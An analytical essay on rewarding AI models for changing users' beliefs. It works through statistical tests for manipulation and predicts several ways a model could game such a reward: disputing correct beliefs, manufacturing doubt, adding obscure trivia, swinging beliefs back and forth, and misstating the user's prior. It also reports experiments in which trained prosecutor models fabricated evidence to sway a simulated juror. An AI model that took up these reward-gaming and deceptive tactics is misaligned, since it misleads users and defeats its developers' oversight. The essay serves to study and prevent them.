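(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left side is the excess movement. On the right, 2p − 1 is fixed once the prior is known. If the average posterior equals the prior, p − q averages zero, so the excess does too.

The honest search passes the test because its average movement, 0.04, equals the average fall in uncertainty, from 0.09 to 0.05. The vague warnings fail because they produce movement of 0.16 while uncertainty rises by 0.16, an excess of 0.32 per conversation. A developer could calculate these figures from priors and posteriors alone, without knowing which functions were safe. The test also works with KL divergence as the measure of movement and entropy as the measure of uncertainty, so a developer who already computes the KL reward could compare its average with the average fall in entropy.

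Movement towards 50% produces an excess, and movement away from it produces a deficit. Groundless agreement that takes a user from 90% to 95%, for example, gives −0.04. An assistant that creates false doubt in some users and false confidence in others might therefore pass, because the two can cancel out. The test also cannot detect any change in a user who starts at exactly 50%, since 2p − 1 is then zero. An assistant could push every undecided user to 75% without producing any excess, although a simple average of the posteriors would reveal the shift. The same problem would arise with one version of the simulated juror used by Wei and colleagues, which started at exactly 50%.

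### How much data the test needs

One long conversation can be enough if the swings are large. A rational person who starts at 90% has at most a 5% chance that their total movement will reach 1.8. If an assistant argued the programmer down to 50% and back up to 90% six times, the total would be 1.92.

When there are many shorter conversations, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using ordinary statistics only if the conversations' total movement is at least 3, a rule of thumb they chose from simulations. Reaching that total would take 19 conversations with the vague warnings, about 75 with the honest search, and 1,200 with agreement that moves users from 90% to 95%.

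The test needs more data to detect subtle faults. In one simulation, people received up to 100 pieces of evidence each and slightly overreacted, treating odds of 3 to 1 as if they were about 3.7 to 1. The test detected this 10% of the time with 10 people, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. The best rival test detected it 14% of the time with 100 people.

Errors in measuring beliefs also look like excess movement. If estimates of the prior are randomly ten points too high or too low, they add 0.02 to the measured excess per update, half as much as all the movement from the honest search. People also show some excess without a chatbot. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. A developer should therefore compare users of the trained assistant with users of an untrained one instead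 of expecting an excess of zero.

Overconfident users are a more serious problem. Suppose programmers who say they are 90% sure are right only 60% of the time, and an assistant proves the truth to each of them. Average movement is 0.33, but uncertainty falls by only 0.09. The assistant fails the test badly because correcting overconfident people moves their beliefs in a predictable direction, just as manipulation does. A developer needs to know whether the users were right to tell the two apart. With simulated users, the developer can avoid the problem by assigning a prior of 90% to a set of claims of which 90% are true.

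### When users are not rational

For a rational user q always equals t, so the divergence reward in its KL form never exceeds the expected gain in accuracy. Real users' beliefs can differ from t even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment, and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Weak evidence therefore tends to move users past t, while strong evidence leaves them short of it. If a hint justifies a drop from 90% to 85% and the programmer drops to 75%, the reward is 0.09 nats and accuracy falls by 0.02. For the failing test in the first table, which was close to proof, the reward was 0.40 less than the gain in accuracy. The reward would therefore favour hints over proof, relative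 to how each affects accuracy.

Users also have to know how pieces of evidence are related. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a patient who takes several medical tests. If the tests tend to be wrong together, a patient who treats them as independent will change their mind too much. A chatbot's sources can also share errors. Suppose the assistant finds the complaint about the programmer's function and then quotes a forum post that copies it. The post adds no evidence, so t stays at 50%, but a programmer who takes it for a second, independent complaint will drop to 10%. The assistant has quoted both sources accurately and is rewarded 1.76 nats for no expected gain in accuracy.

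Some evidence suggests that people respond mainly to facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by 11.6 points when the AI supplied facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, and by 3.8 points when it supplied no facts. Most of the drop therefore seems to have depended on facts, but belief still fell about a third as much without them. Even that smaller shift would have made people more accurate where the theories were false, but a similar shift away from a true belief would do harm and earn the AI the same reward.

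Simulated users may have biases of their own. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had language models reason about forecasting questions, opinions from a debate forum and reviews of scientific papers. Another model rated how strongly they believed each claim while they reasoned. The researchers measured whether a model's starting belief predicted how that belief would change, which should not happen if the model reasons rationally. In 51 of 54 set-ups where a model reasoned step by step, higher starting beliefs went with more upward changes. On the forecasting questions, predictions were less accurate where this effect was stronger.

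The models in that study reasoned alone, so simulated users reading an assistant's replies may behave differently. But a simulator that tends to become more confident in its initial answers would show too little movement, which could hide the extra movement caused by manufactured doubt. Before relying on the test, a developer would need to give the simulator evidence of known strength and measure how far its answers drift.

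## What a model can learn to do for this reward

A model can learn to exploit a reward without intending to, because its replies vary by chance and training makes the higher-scoring ones more common. GRPO, the training method that Wei and colleagues used, has the model write several replies to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose a model writes eight replies to the programmer who is 90% sure that a function is safe. Seven replies agree and score 0.05 each. The eighth gives a vague warning about threads and scores 0.40. The average is about 0.09, so the update makes the warning more likely and agreement less likely, even though the programmer is right.

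Over thousands of prompts, updates like this could teach a model at least five habits. Researchers have seen habits similar to some of these in other systems, and the rest are predictions from the formula.

### Disputing what the user has right

Confirming a correct belief earns very little, at most 0.01 when the user is already 99% sure. To earn more from such users, the model has to find something to dispute, and it usually can, because most sentences have an exception or an imprecise word. If the programmer writes that the function is thread-safe, the model might reply that this isn't quite right, since no function is safe when its caller misuses it. This objection is true but irrelevant, yet a programmer who takes it as a comment on this function might become only 70% sure. That drop would earn 0.20, four times what agreement earned.

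To the user, a contrarian assistant seems knowledgeable and slightly pedantic. A single conversation may not reveal the contrarianism, because a reply that corrects a real mistake can begin in the same way. A developer can learn more by giving the model the same question from two users with opposite beliefs, one sure that a function is safe and the other sure that it isn't. An honest assistant that knows the answer agrees with one and corrects the other. A sycophantic assistant agrees with both, and a contrarian one disputes both. The developer can run this test without knowing the right answer, although a model that doesn't know the answer might reasonably express doubt to both users.

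This habit is only a prediction. The closest trained system is Wei and colleagues' prosecutor model, which argued for one side whatever the juror thought, so its training would not have taught it to oppose people in general.

### Manufacturing doubt

A model can correct a user only when the user is wrong and there is evidence to show it, but it can give anyone a vague warning. Suppose a hundred programmers are each 90% sure that a different function is safe, and ten of them are wrong. A model that corrects those ten and agrees with the rest averages a reward of 0.125 per conversation. A model that also gives the other ninety vague warnings averages 0.44. The second model still corrects every mistake, so a developer who tested it only on users who were wrong would find no fault with it.

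The doubt looks like caution to the user. The assistant mentions that some developers have had problems or that experts disagree, or it lists as many points against a claim as for it even though the evidence is lopsided.

Tobacco companies used a similar strategy against the evidence that smoking causes disease. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson included the line "Doubt is our product." The industry only had to keep the public believing that the science was unsettled, not prove that cigarettes were safe. Executives chose this strategy deliberately, but a model could learn it simply because replies that raised doubt scored higher.

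A reviewer can catch manufactured doubt by asking whether the warning would fit equally well if the user were right, as general remarks about threads would. A developer can automate this check by swapping in a function known to be safe and seeing whether the model still gives the warning. A fall in the average confidence of well-calibrated users over many conversations would also reveal manufactured doubt.

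Nobody appears to have observed a model learning this habit from a divergence reward. Wei and colleagues tracked 11 misaligned tactics, including "discouragement", which they define as lowering people's confidence to influence them. But the tactics that grew most in training were false information, misrepresentation and telling the juror outright what to believe.

### Changing the subject to something obscure

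People have weak beliefs about most things, and these are easy to change. Suppose the assistant answers the programmer's question and adds that the library's first version came out on a Tuesday. A programmer who didn't know the day would have given Tuesday a probability of one in seven. If they now give it 99%, the belief shift is 0.85, more than the 0.80 for proving that the function was unsafe. KL divergence also ranks the Tuesday fact higher, at 1.87 nats against 1.76 for the bug.

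Checking facts would not stop this habit, because the remark may be true. The habit earns reward only if the assistant's reply can determine which claims count. A developer could prevent it by choosing those claims before the assistant replies, but the assistant would then earn nothing for raising an important point that nobody had listed.

The user sees answers that include asides about curiosities. A reviewer can detect this habit by deleting each aside and asking whether the user would then do anything differently.

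### The noisy-TV problem

Researchers in reinforcement learning have known a version of this problem for decades. They train agents, which are programs that act in an environment, such as a maze, and learn from rewards. If the only reward is at the far end of the maze, an agent may never find it, so designers often add a bonus for curiosity. A simple bonus grows with the agent's error in predicting what it will see next. But if one wall of the maze holds a television showing random static, the agent can't predict the next frame, so it can stay and earn the bonus indefinitely without learning anything.

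*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to the early 1990s, soon after the first curiosity bonuses of this kind. Experiments have since confirmed it in trained agents. When *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) added a noisy TV to a maze, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still found the goal after long training. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent pursuing a goal. Other researchers have given agents a "remote control", an action that turns on the noise. These agents are closer to a chat assistant, which can produce something novel at any time.

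Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, show exactly where the bonus goes wrong. For an ideal Bayesian predictor,

expected surprise = information gained about the environment + randomness of the observation.

The first term shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, but the second stays the same, so an agent that seeks surprise ends up seeking randomness.

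The usual remedy is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in prediction error:

reward = error before learning − error after learning.

Static earns nothing because the agent's predictions of it never improve. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested a version of this remedy with pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the same picture again, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Their reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps, but a rival bonus based on how different the pictures looked kept favouring the random digits. In a simulated driving task, adding a source of noise reduced the area their agent explored by 12%, compared with 33% to 86% for six rivals. Without the noise, however, four of those rivals explored more than their agent.

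The divergence reward partly avoids the noisy TV problem because it depends on changes in belief rather than on unpredictable sights. The problem returns if any detail can count as a claim, because the assistant can then earn reward by changing what the user believes about trivial details, such as whether the top left pixel was white.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that curiosity bonuses based on information gain fall to zero once the agent is sufficiently sure how its environment works. A chat assistant's reward depends instead on what its users don't know, so it can earn the same reward thousands of times by telling the same piece of trivia to new users.

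To apply learning progress to conversation, a developer would reward the assistant for facts that improve the user's predictions about something else. Elmoznino and colleagues designed a similar reward for artificial agents, which compares how well a model predicts later observations with and without a given earlier one. A developer could give simulated programmers a task after the conversation, such as deciding whether to add a lock, and reward the assistant only if they do better than programmers who never saw the reply. The detail about Tuesday would earn nothing because it wouldn't help with the task. But the developer would need tasks with known answers, and the assistant would still learn to neglect whatever the tasks didn't cover.

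For chat assistants, then, this habit is a prediction, though a well-supported one given how often trained agents have fallen for noise.

### Moving the user away and back

If the reward adds up the absolute shift in belief after every reply, an assistant can earn more by moving the user's belief back and forth than by answering directly. Suppose the programmer's function is unsafe. An assistant that shows the failing test straight away lowers the programmer's confidence that it is safe from 90% to 10% and earns 0.80. Another assistant raises a vague worry (90% to 40%), then offers reassurance (40% to 80%), and only then shows the test (80% to 10%). It earns 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.70 = 1.60, twice as much, although the programmer ends up with the same belief.

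The user may mistake this for a thorough discussion in which the assistant kept thinking. A developer can detect it by comparing the total movement in belief over a conversation with the distance between the first belief and the last, which here are 1.60 and 0.80. Honest conversations also reverse direction when new evidence turns up, so the baseline again comes from the untrained model.

Rewarding movement in only one direction would not solve the problem. If the function is safe and the developer rewards only rises in confidence, an assistant can lower the programmer's confidence from 90% to 50%, raise it back to 90% for a reward of 0.40, and repeat. A belief that ends where it began has risen as much as it has fallen, so this scheme rewards half of all the movement.

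Trained agents have exploited this kind of reward since at least 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. According to their account, quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such faults to bonuses that are not differences in a "potential", a number assigned to each position. These differences add up to zero around a loop, so the agent gains nothing by circling. Rewarding the change in a user's accuracy score stops a model from profiting by swinging the user's beliefs back and forth for the same reason.

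Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, isolated the effect by training agents to cross a small grid, with a bonus for each step that brought them closer to the goal. In 20 runs the agents lost no points for moving away, and none of the 20 learned the task. After training, they went in loops in almost every trial. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares could earn about 2 points in the long run, roughly as much as reaching the goal. In another 20 runs the bonus was based on the same distances, but agents lost points for moving away, and 17 of them learned the task.

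Language models trained to correct themselves can exploit a related weakness. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) warns that a model rewarded only for improving between its first and second answers may make the first one worse to leave more room for improvement. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports seeing this exploit in its own training code, and therefore checks that first answers do not become less accurate during training. It is still only a prediction that an assistant would learn to swing a user's beliefs back and forth, but trained systems have already learned to go in circles and to create problems that they then solve.

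### Correcting a belief the user does not hold

The last habit exploits the estimate of the prior. Suppose the programmer writes, "I think it's safe as long as each thread has its own buffer", and is right. The assistant replies that many people assume this function is always safe, but each thread needs its own buffer. The programmer already gave that claim 95% and now gives it 97%, so the true shift is 0.02. But if the model that estimates beliefs reads the whole exchange, it may infer from the assistant's wording that the programmer had thought the function was always safe. An estimated prior of 10% would raise the reward to 0.87.

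Nothing in the reply is false, and an outside reader might admire it. The programmer is most likely to object, so a rise in users answering "that's what I said" would be a useful warning sign. A developer can also prevent the simplest form of the exploit by having a separate model estimate the prior before the assistant writes anything. This becomes harder later in a conversation, once the user has begun responding to the assistant's version of their view.

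Estimating the shift a second time, from a different point of view, could also help. Chen and colleagues found that asking language models to judge an argument as an outside observer made all of them more resistant to persuasion. If a correction earns a high reward under only one of the two estimates, it is worth checking more closely.

Researchers have observed a milder form of this fault in *AutoDiscovery*, which nobody had trained to exploit its outdated priors. When *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* showed the model relevant earlier findings and recalculated surprise, the number of surprising hypotheses fell from about 85 to 53 out of 200. Human experts reviewed only 44 neuroscience and 32 social science hypotheses that the system had found surprising, and judged that earlier findings already pointed to 30% and 25% of them, respectively. It is still a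 prediction that an assistant would go further and deliberately misstate a user's view.

### When users stop trusting a contrarian

A user who notices that an assistant disputes everything should stop taking its objections seriously. Suppose again that programmers are 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and that the assistant always disputes wrong beliefs but also disputes some correct ones. The table shows the assistant's average reward, in nats, from two groups of users. Trusting users assume that it disputes one in nine correct beliefs, whatever the true rate. Informed users know that rate and follow Bayes' rule.

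| Correct beliefs disputed | Reward from trusting users | Reward from informed users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| One in nine | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| All | 0.51 | 0 |

Every needless objection raises the reward when users are trusting, but when they are informed, the best policy is never to dispute a correct belief. Losing users' trust could therefore be enough to prevent gratuitous disagreement, but only if that loss affects the reward during training. A simulated user who starts afresh in each conversation, as the juror did for Wei and colleagues, never learns the assistant's habits. Real users can learn them only when they find out who was right, which might take years if the disagreement is about a rare threading fault.

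Distrust also harms users. If the assistant disputes half of all correct beliefs, an informed programmer who wrongly believes their function is safe remains 82% sure that it is safe after the assistant objects.

### Penalties and competing rewards

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model drifts away from its original behaviour. The penalty is a KL divergence too, but it compares the replies of the new and original models, not the user's beliefs. In the standard form, the policy that scores best satisfies

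new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives the programmer a vague warning 1% of the time and agrees the other 99%. The warning earns 0.35 more than agreement. With β = 0.35, the new model would give the warning about 3% of the time, and with β = 0.1 about 25%. With β = 0.01 it would almost never agree.

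Wei and colleagues set this weight at 0.01, and fabrication still more than quadrupled. Their training method rescales rewards, so the formula is only a rough guide to their result. A penalty would be enough if its weight were comparable to the extra reward an exploit could earn and the original model rarely used that exploit. But a penalty that strong would also hold back useful corrections and preserve any sycophancy the original model had.

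A competing reward for helpfulness could stop the exploits from increasing the model's total reward. If the two rewards have equal weight, a grader would have to mark the vague warning down by more than 0.35, because it earns 0.35 more than agreement. A grader who knows the function is safe could do this, but one who sees only the conversation might prefer the warning because it sounds responsible. A helpfulness reward therefore works better against irrelevant trivia than against vague warnings, since a grader can recognise trivia without knowing whether the user was right.

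Wei and colleagues tried a more targeted version. A second model looked for the 11 misaligned tactics in each game, and each one it found reduced the prosecutor's reward by 0.3. The average number of tactics fell by more than half, but the prosecutor's persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter over training. Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics. Tactics that distorted the evidence were harder to remove. A grader can recognise an order to change one's mind from the wording alone, but it has to check the evidence to recognise a distortion.

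## Why choosing the most surprising answer selects for error

The five habits in the last section are all ways to exploit the divergence reward, but the reward would favour errors even in a model that always gave its honest best answer. Most of its errors would contradict a user who was right, and answers that contradict what the user believes tend to earn a high reward.

### What a disagreement reveals

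Suppose a hundred programmers each have an opinion about whether a function is safe, and ninety of them are right. They ask a model that answers such questions correctly 80% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to theirs. The model wrongly contradicts a programmer who is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and rightly contradicts one who is wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. When the two disagree, then, the chance that the programmer is right is

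0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69.

The model is wrong in 20% of its answers overall, but in 69% of those that contradict the programmer using it. When the two agree, both are right 97% of the time.

Disagreement would still earn more reward even if the user weighed the two opinions correctly. The user's confidence would fall from 90% to 69% after a disagreement, for a reward of 0.21, but rise only to 97% after an agreement, for a reward of 0.07. Training would therefore strengthen whatever led the model to disagree, which in most cases is a fault, such as confusing two functions with similar names. If the model's accuracy then fell to 70%, only 21% of its objections would be right, down from 31%.

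The problem gets worse when training compares several answers to the same question, as GRPO does. Suppose the model writes n answers, each with a separate 80% chance of being right, and any answer that contradicts the programmer scores higher than one that agrees. If the programmer is right, the top answer is right only when all n answers are. If the programmer is wrong, one right answer is enough. The accuracy of the top answer is therefore

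0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

This gives an accuracy of 80% with one answer, 67% with two, 47% with four and 25% with eight. A model that is right 99% of the time falls to 93% with eight answers. Real models tend to repeat the same mistake when they answer a question several times, so their accuracy would fall less.

### When the model knows more than the user

The 69% depends on the user being more reliable than the model. If u is the chance that the user is right and m the chance that the model is, the odds that the model is right when they disagree are

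[m / (1 − m)] ÷ [u / (1 − u)].

A disagreement therefore favours whichever of the two is more reliable.

| User is right | Model is right | How often they disagree | Model is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 26% | 31% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 14% | 68% |
| 90% | 99% | 11% | 92% |
| 60% | 80% | 44% | 73% |
| 99% | 95% | 6% | 16% |

A model that is right 99% of the time is worth listening to when it contradicts someone who is right 90% of the time. This may be the situation for many documented facts that a programmer half remembers and a good model rarely gets wrong. But a model that is right 95% of the time is usually mistaken when it contradicts someone who is right 99% of the time, as people may be about their own work or symptoms. The divergence reward is the same in both situations if the users' beliefs move equally far.

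The calculation also assumes that the programmers and the model make mistakes independently. If they learned from the same faulty tutorial, they will often be wrong together, and those errors never appear as disagreements. When they do disagree, the more reliable side is then even more likely to be right. For example, if both are wrong about six of the hundred functions instead of two, they disagree about 18, and the programmers are right about 14 of those, or 78%.

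### Forecasters who compete for attention

Economists have studied a similar incentive among professional forecasters. Newspapers that survey them often publish an article about whoever came closest, which rewards being the only one to get it right. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes how this reward affects the forecasts.

In the model, everyone starts with the same expectation, and each forecaster also has private information. Suppose the shared expectation is that the economy will grow by 2%, while one forecaster's research points to 4%. If the two are equally precise, the honest forecast is halfway between them, at 3%.

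Now suppose the closest forecast wins a prize, and forecasters who tie for it split the money. A forecaster's expected winnings are then proportional to

chance of being right ÷ number of rivals who are right too.

The chance of being right peaks at 3%, and near a peak a small move costs almost nothing. But the rivals' forecasts crowd around 2%, so moving further away from 2% immediately reduces the number of people likely to share the prize. The forecaster gains by going a little above 3%. Everyone else has the same incentive, and with very many contestants the forecasts settle where the weight on private information is

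C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν,

where τ is the precision of the private information and ν that of the shared expectation (precision is one divided by the variance). The honest weight is τ/(τ + ν). With equal precision, the contest weight is 0.62 instead of 0.50, so the forecaster announces 3.24%.

The exaggeration is proportionally greatest among people with little to add. If their private research is only a tenth as precise as the shared expectation, the honest weight on it is 0.09 and the contest weight is 0.27. The formula then implies that their average squared error is 26% larger than if they had ignored their research and repeated the shared expectation. Readers who know the contest's rules could in principle undo the exaggeration, but readers who take the forecasts at face value would do better with the shared expectation.

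Wanting a good reputation can have the opposite effect. Suppose an audience expects honesty and judges forecasters by how good their private information seems to have been. If a forecaster predicts 3% growth, the audience infers that the forecaster's research pointed to 4%, and later compares that 4% with actual growth. The forecaster expects 3% growth, so would rather seem to have found 3%. Someone whose research pointed to 3% would honestly forecast 2.5%, so the forecaster announces 2.5%.

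| Forecaster's aim | Weight on private information | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 3.00% |
| Winning the contest | 0.62 | 3.24% |
| Seeming well informed to a trusting audience | 0.25 | 2.50% |

This caution ends once the audience understands the incentive. Forecasts then stop leaning towards the consensus but become vaguer, perhaps indicating only whether growth will be high or low. The result also assumes that forecasters don't know how talented they are. Those who do know have a reason to exaggerate, because talented forecasters' honest predictions stray further from the consensus, so a bold forecast looks like a sign of talent.

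*Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) finds a similar motive in decision makers who want to seem able. They contradict prevailing opinion and other people's recommendations more than the evidence justifies, and some refuse free advice. Their advisers, even those who care only about the outcome, expect this and distort their recommendations. Levy's earlier working paper, *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (2000), finds excessive contradiction even without a contest or competition for jobs. Users of a contrarian assistant might adapt as these advisers do, by overstating their opinions or withholding them, which would make the assistant's estimate of their beliefs less accurate too.

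### What real forecasters do

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) begins with an even simpler model, in which all forecasters have identical information. If their pay depends only on publicity, the number who forecast each outcome is proportional to its probability. If growth has a 30% chance of being 2% and a 10% chance of being 4%, three times as many people forecast 2% as 4%. Some still forecast 4%, though everyone agrees that 2% is more likely. If pay also depends on accuracy, the forecasts bunch together.

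One study tested whether forecasters who need publicity stray further from the consensus, using 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth published over about twenty years in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Industrial corporations use forecasts mainly for planning, so they should care about accuracy, while independent forecasters need publicity to attract clients. The corporations' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points, and the independents' by 0.82 points. The independents also made the largest errors. The consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records, and its typical error was 22% below the average forecaster's. Part of that advantage comes from averaging, which cancels out individual errors.

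The pattern fits the theory, but the type of employer explained only 10% of the variation in how far forecasts strayed. Independent forecasters may also have had poorer information or more faith in their own judgment. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* partly addresses this problem with an Israeli survey of inflation forecasts that controlled what participants learned about the consensus, and found a significant tendency to move away from it. But *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* found that even individual forecasters who do not call themselves professionals revise their predictions too much in response to news. They presumably have less to gain from publicity, so overconfidence or some other error probably explains part of the exaggeration.

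Unlike a forecasting contest, the divergence reward does not depend on being right. A closer comparison is the Rolodex hypothesis, which Laster and colleagues mention but do not test, named after the card files in which journalists kept phone numbers. The hypothesis is that journalists who want a range of opinions call the economist who always predicts a crash, so an extreme opinion brings publicity whether or not it proves correct, and the forecaster lacks the incentive to be accurate that a contest provides.

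### Surprising findings in science

Scientific journals and newspapers also favour surprising claims, and researchers can check some of those claims by repeating the original studies. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported the results of repeating 100 studies from three leading journals. Of the 97 studies that had originally reported an effect, 36% produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction when repeated. More surprising findings were less likely to replicate (correlation −0.24).

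This correlation is modest. It would arise if, for example, 24% of the more surprising half of the findings replicated and 48% of the less surprising half did. The analysis was exploratory, and the relationship was weaker on some other measures of replication. The original study's p-value predicted replication somewhat better, with a correlation of −0.33 (a lower p-value indicates stronger evidence).

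Surprising results would be wrong more often even if all research were honest. Suppose studies detect 80% of real effects and wrongly report an effect in 5% of cases where there is none. If half the hypotheses tested are true, 94% of the positive results are correct. If only one in ten is true, as with surprising hypotheses, 64% are correct. The research is equally careful in both cases, but a journal that preferred the surprising results would publish more errors.

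Those errors can also attract more attention than sound results. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations of 80 papers from psychology, economics and the general journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap persisted after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations acknowledged them. Before the replications, experts in betting markets had predicted fairly well which papers would replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to interesting results, though their data cannot show that this is the cause.

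Later discussion has weakened some of these claims. The press release said that papers that cannot be replicated are cited "153 times more", but statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024) corrects this to 153 more citations. Gelman also objects to classifying papers as replicable or not by whether one repeat study passed a p-value threshold. When Serra-Garcia and Gneezy instead measured how much of the original effect had survived, full replication was associated with 85 fewer citations than complete failure, a difference just short of statistical significance. Two other analyses, without the economics and general-science papers, found no difference in citations.

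A reader commenting under Gelman's post offers a simpler explanation than lenient reviewers. Strange results are more likely to be flukes and to attract citations, so flukes would be cited more often even if reviewers treated every paper alike. This explanation is the closest to the problem with the divergence reward, because it doesn't assume that anyone is careless or dishonest.

Newspapers seem to select in the same way. Times Higher Education reports on a study of more than 14,000 psychology papers, in which papers with more media attention had lower predicted chances of replicating. A machine-learning model made these predictions from each paper's text, so the estimates are less certain than results from repeated experiments.

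The 36% replication rate from 2015 is also not a fixed rate for social science. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers across many fields, and 55% replicated. Even with a higher overall rate, surprising claims are still at a disadvantage, because improbable hypotheses need stronger evidence than probable ones.

### The value of a surprise that survives testing

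Surprising claims can still be valuable. Science advances partly by overturning expectations, and a true correction teaches a user far more than a confirmation. On the logarithmic score, a programmer who is 90% sure gains 2.30 nats from proof that they are wrong and 0.11 from proof that they are right. A model trained never to contradict users who are usually right would withhold its most valuable answers.

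The divergence reward fails because it favors surprise before anyone has tested the claim. Suppose the hundred programmers test each of the 26 functions on which they and the model disagree, and the test is correct 95% of the time. It will support the model in about 7.6 of the 8 cases where the model is right and 0.9 of the 18 where it is wrong. The model is right in 31% of all the disagreements, but in 89% of those where the test supports it. Rewarding surprise in those cases would mostly reward real corrections, which is why AutoDiscovery counts a surprise only after an experiment.

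Some journals avoid the problem by reviewing a study's design before the researchers collect any data, a practice called registered reports. Reviewers don't yet have a result, so they cannot be lenient because it is exciting. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy recommend the practice to reduce the incentive to publish only remarkable findings.

One test may not be enough for a very surprising claim. In the earlier example, where one hypothesis in ten was true, a positive result was correct 64% of the time. A second positive result from an independent study would raise this to 97%. Programmers can often run such tests in minutes, but a disagreement about a medical prognosis may take years to settle.

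## Experiments that select or train models for belief change

Several teams have rewarded models for changing a listener's beliefs, or selected the replies that changed people's beliefs most. The researchers always chose the direction of change in advance. This matters less when the listener starts out confident and the model has to argue the other side, so some of the experiments come close to testing the divergence reward directly.

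### A prosecutor and a simulated juror

Wei and colleagues used 1,221 criminal trials heard between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor, and a larger model played the juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether the prosecutor had invented anything. They trained the prosecutors on 1,121 cases for 100 steps and kept the other 100 cases for testing.

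The reward for raising the juror's belief did not depend on whether the prosecutor's claims were true, although the prosecutor was prompted to be honest about what it presented.

The stubborn juror started out 10% sure of guilt. Training raised the average shift in this juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.90. The trained prosecutors therefore left the juror about 96% sure of guilt on average. If one defendant in ten had been guilty, a rational juror facing an honest prosecutor would have ended at 10% on average. The researchers assigned the 10% without regard to how many defendants were guilty, so wrongful convictions cannot be counted from these figures. But a juror who ends up nearly certain in almost every case is no longer distinguishing strong cases from weak ones.

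The prosecutors also fabricated more evidence after training. In games against the stubborn juror, they went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six. The number of different misaligned tactics they used per game rose by more than 25%.

In one test case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video", neither of which was in the evidence. It also said the bag had been in a room only one of the defendants could enter, although a constable had testified that the key was on the outside of the door. It then said the probability of guilt was now over 90%.

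### Why the stubborn juror made things worse

The smaller model fabricated evidence in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror, who started at 50%, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn juror. The jurors' instructions may explain the difference. The researchers told the stubborn juror to discount weak or rhetorical arguments and to hold out for specific, well-supported proof. A prosecutor with a short list of real evidence can supply more specifics only by making them up. The researchers also told both jurors that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true", so neither had a reason to question an invented document. Real users would have more reason to be suspicious.

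The stubborn juror is also the closest thing to a test of the divergence reward. For a listener who starts at 10%, that reward would be up to 0.90 for movement towards guilt and at most 0.10 for movement towards innocence, so the prosecutor's incentive would have been almost the same. For the neutral juror, the reward would have been equal for either verdict, and the model could have argued for whichever was easier.

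Wei and colleagues also tested the trained models outside the courtroom, on two tasks they had not been trained on, selling a house to a buyer and advising a patient on nutrition. There too, both models fabricated substantially more claims than before training, and the number more than doubled for the larger one. A later run with a 14-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but the researchers did not test larger models or human listeners.

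*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found a similar pattern in models trained on feedback from simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. As the models became better at winning over their audiences, they misbehaved more. Two training methods had similar effects on misbehaviour on average, which suggests that the problem is not specific to one algorithm.

### Whether the prosecutor knew it was lying

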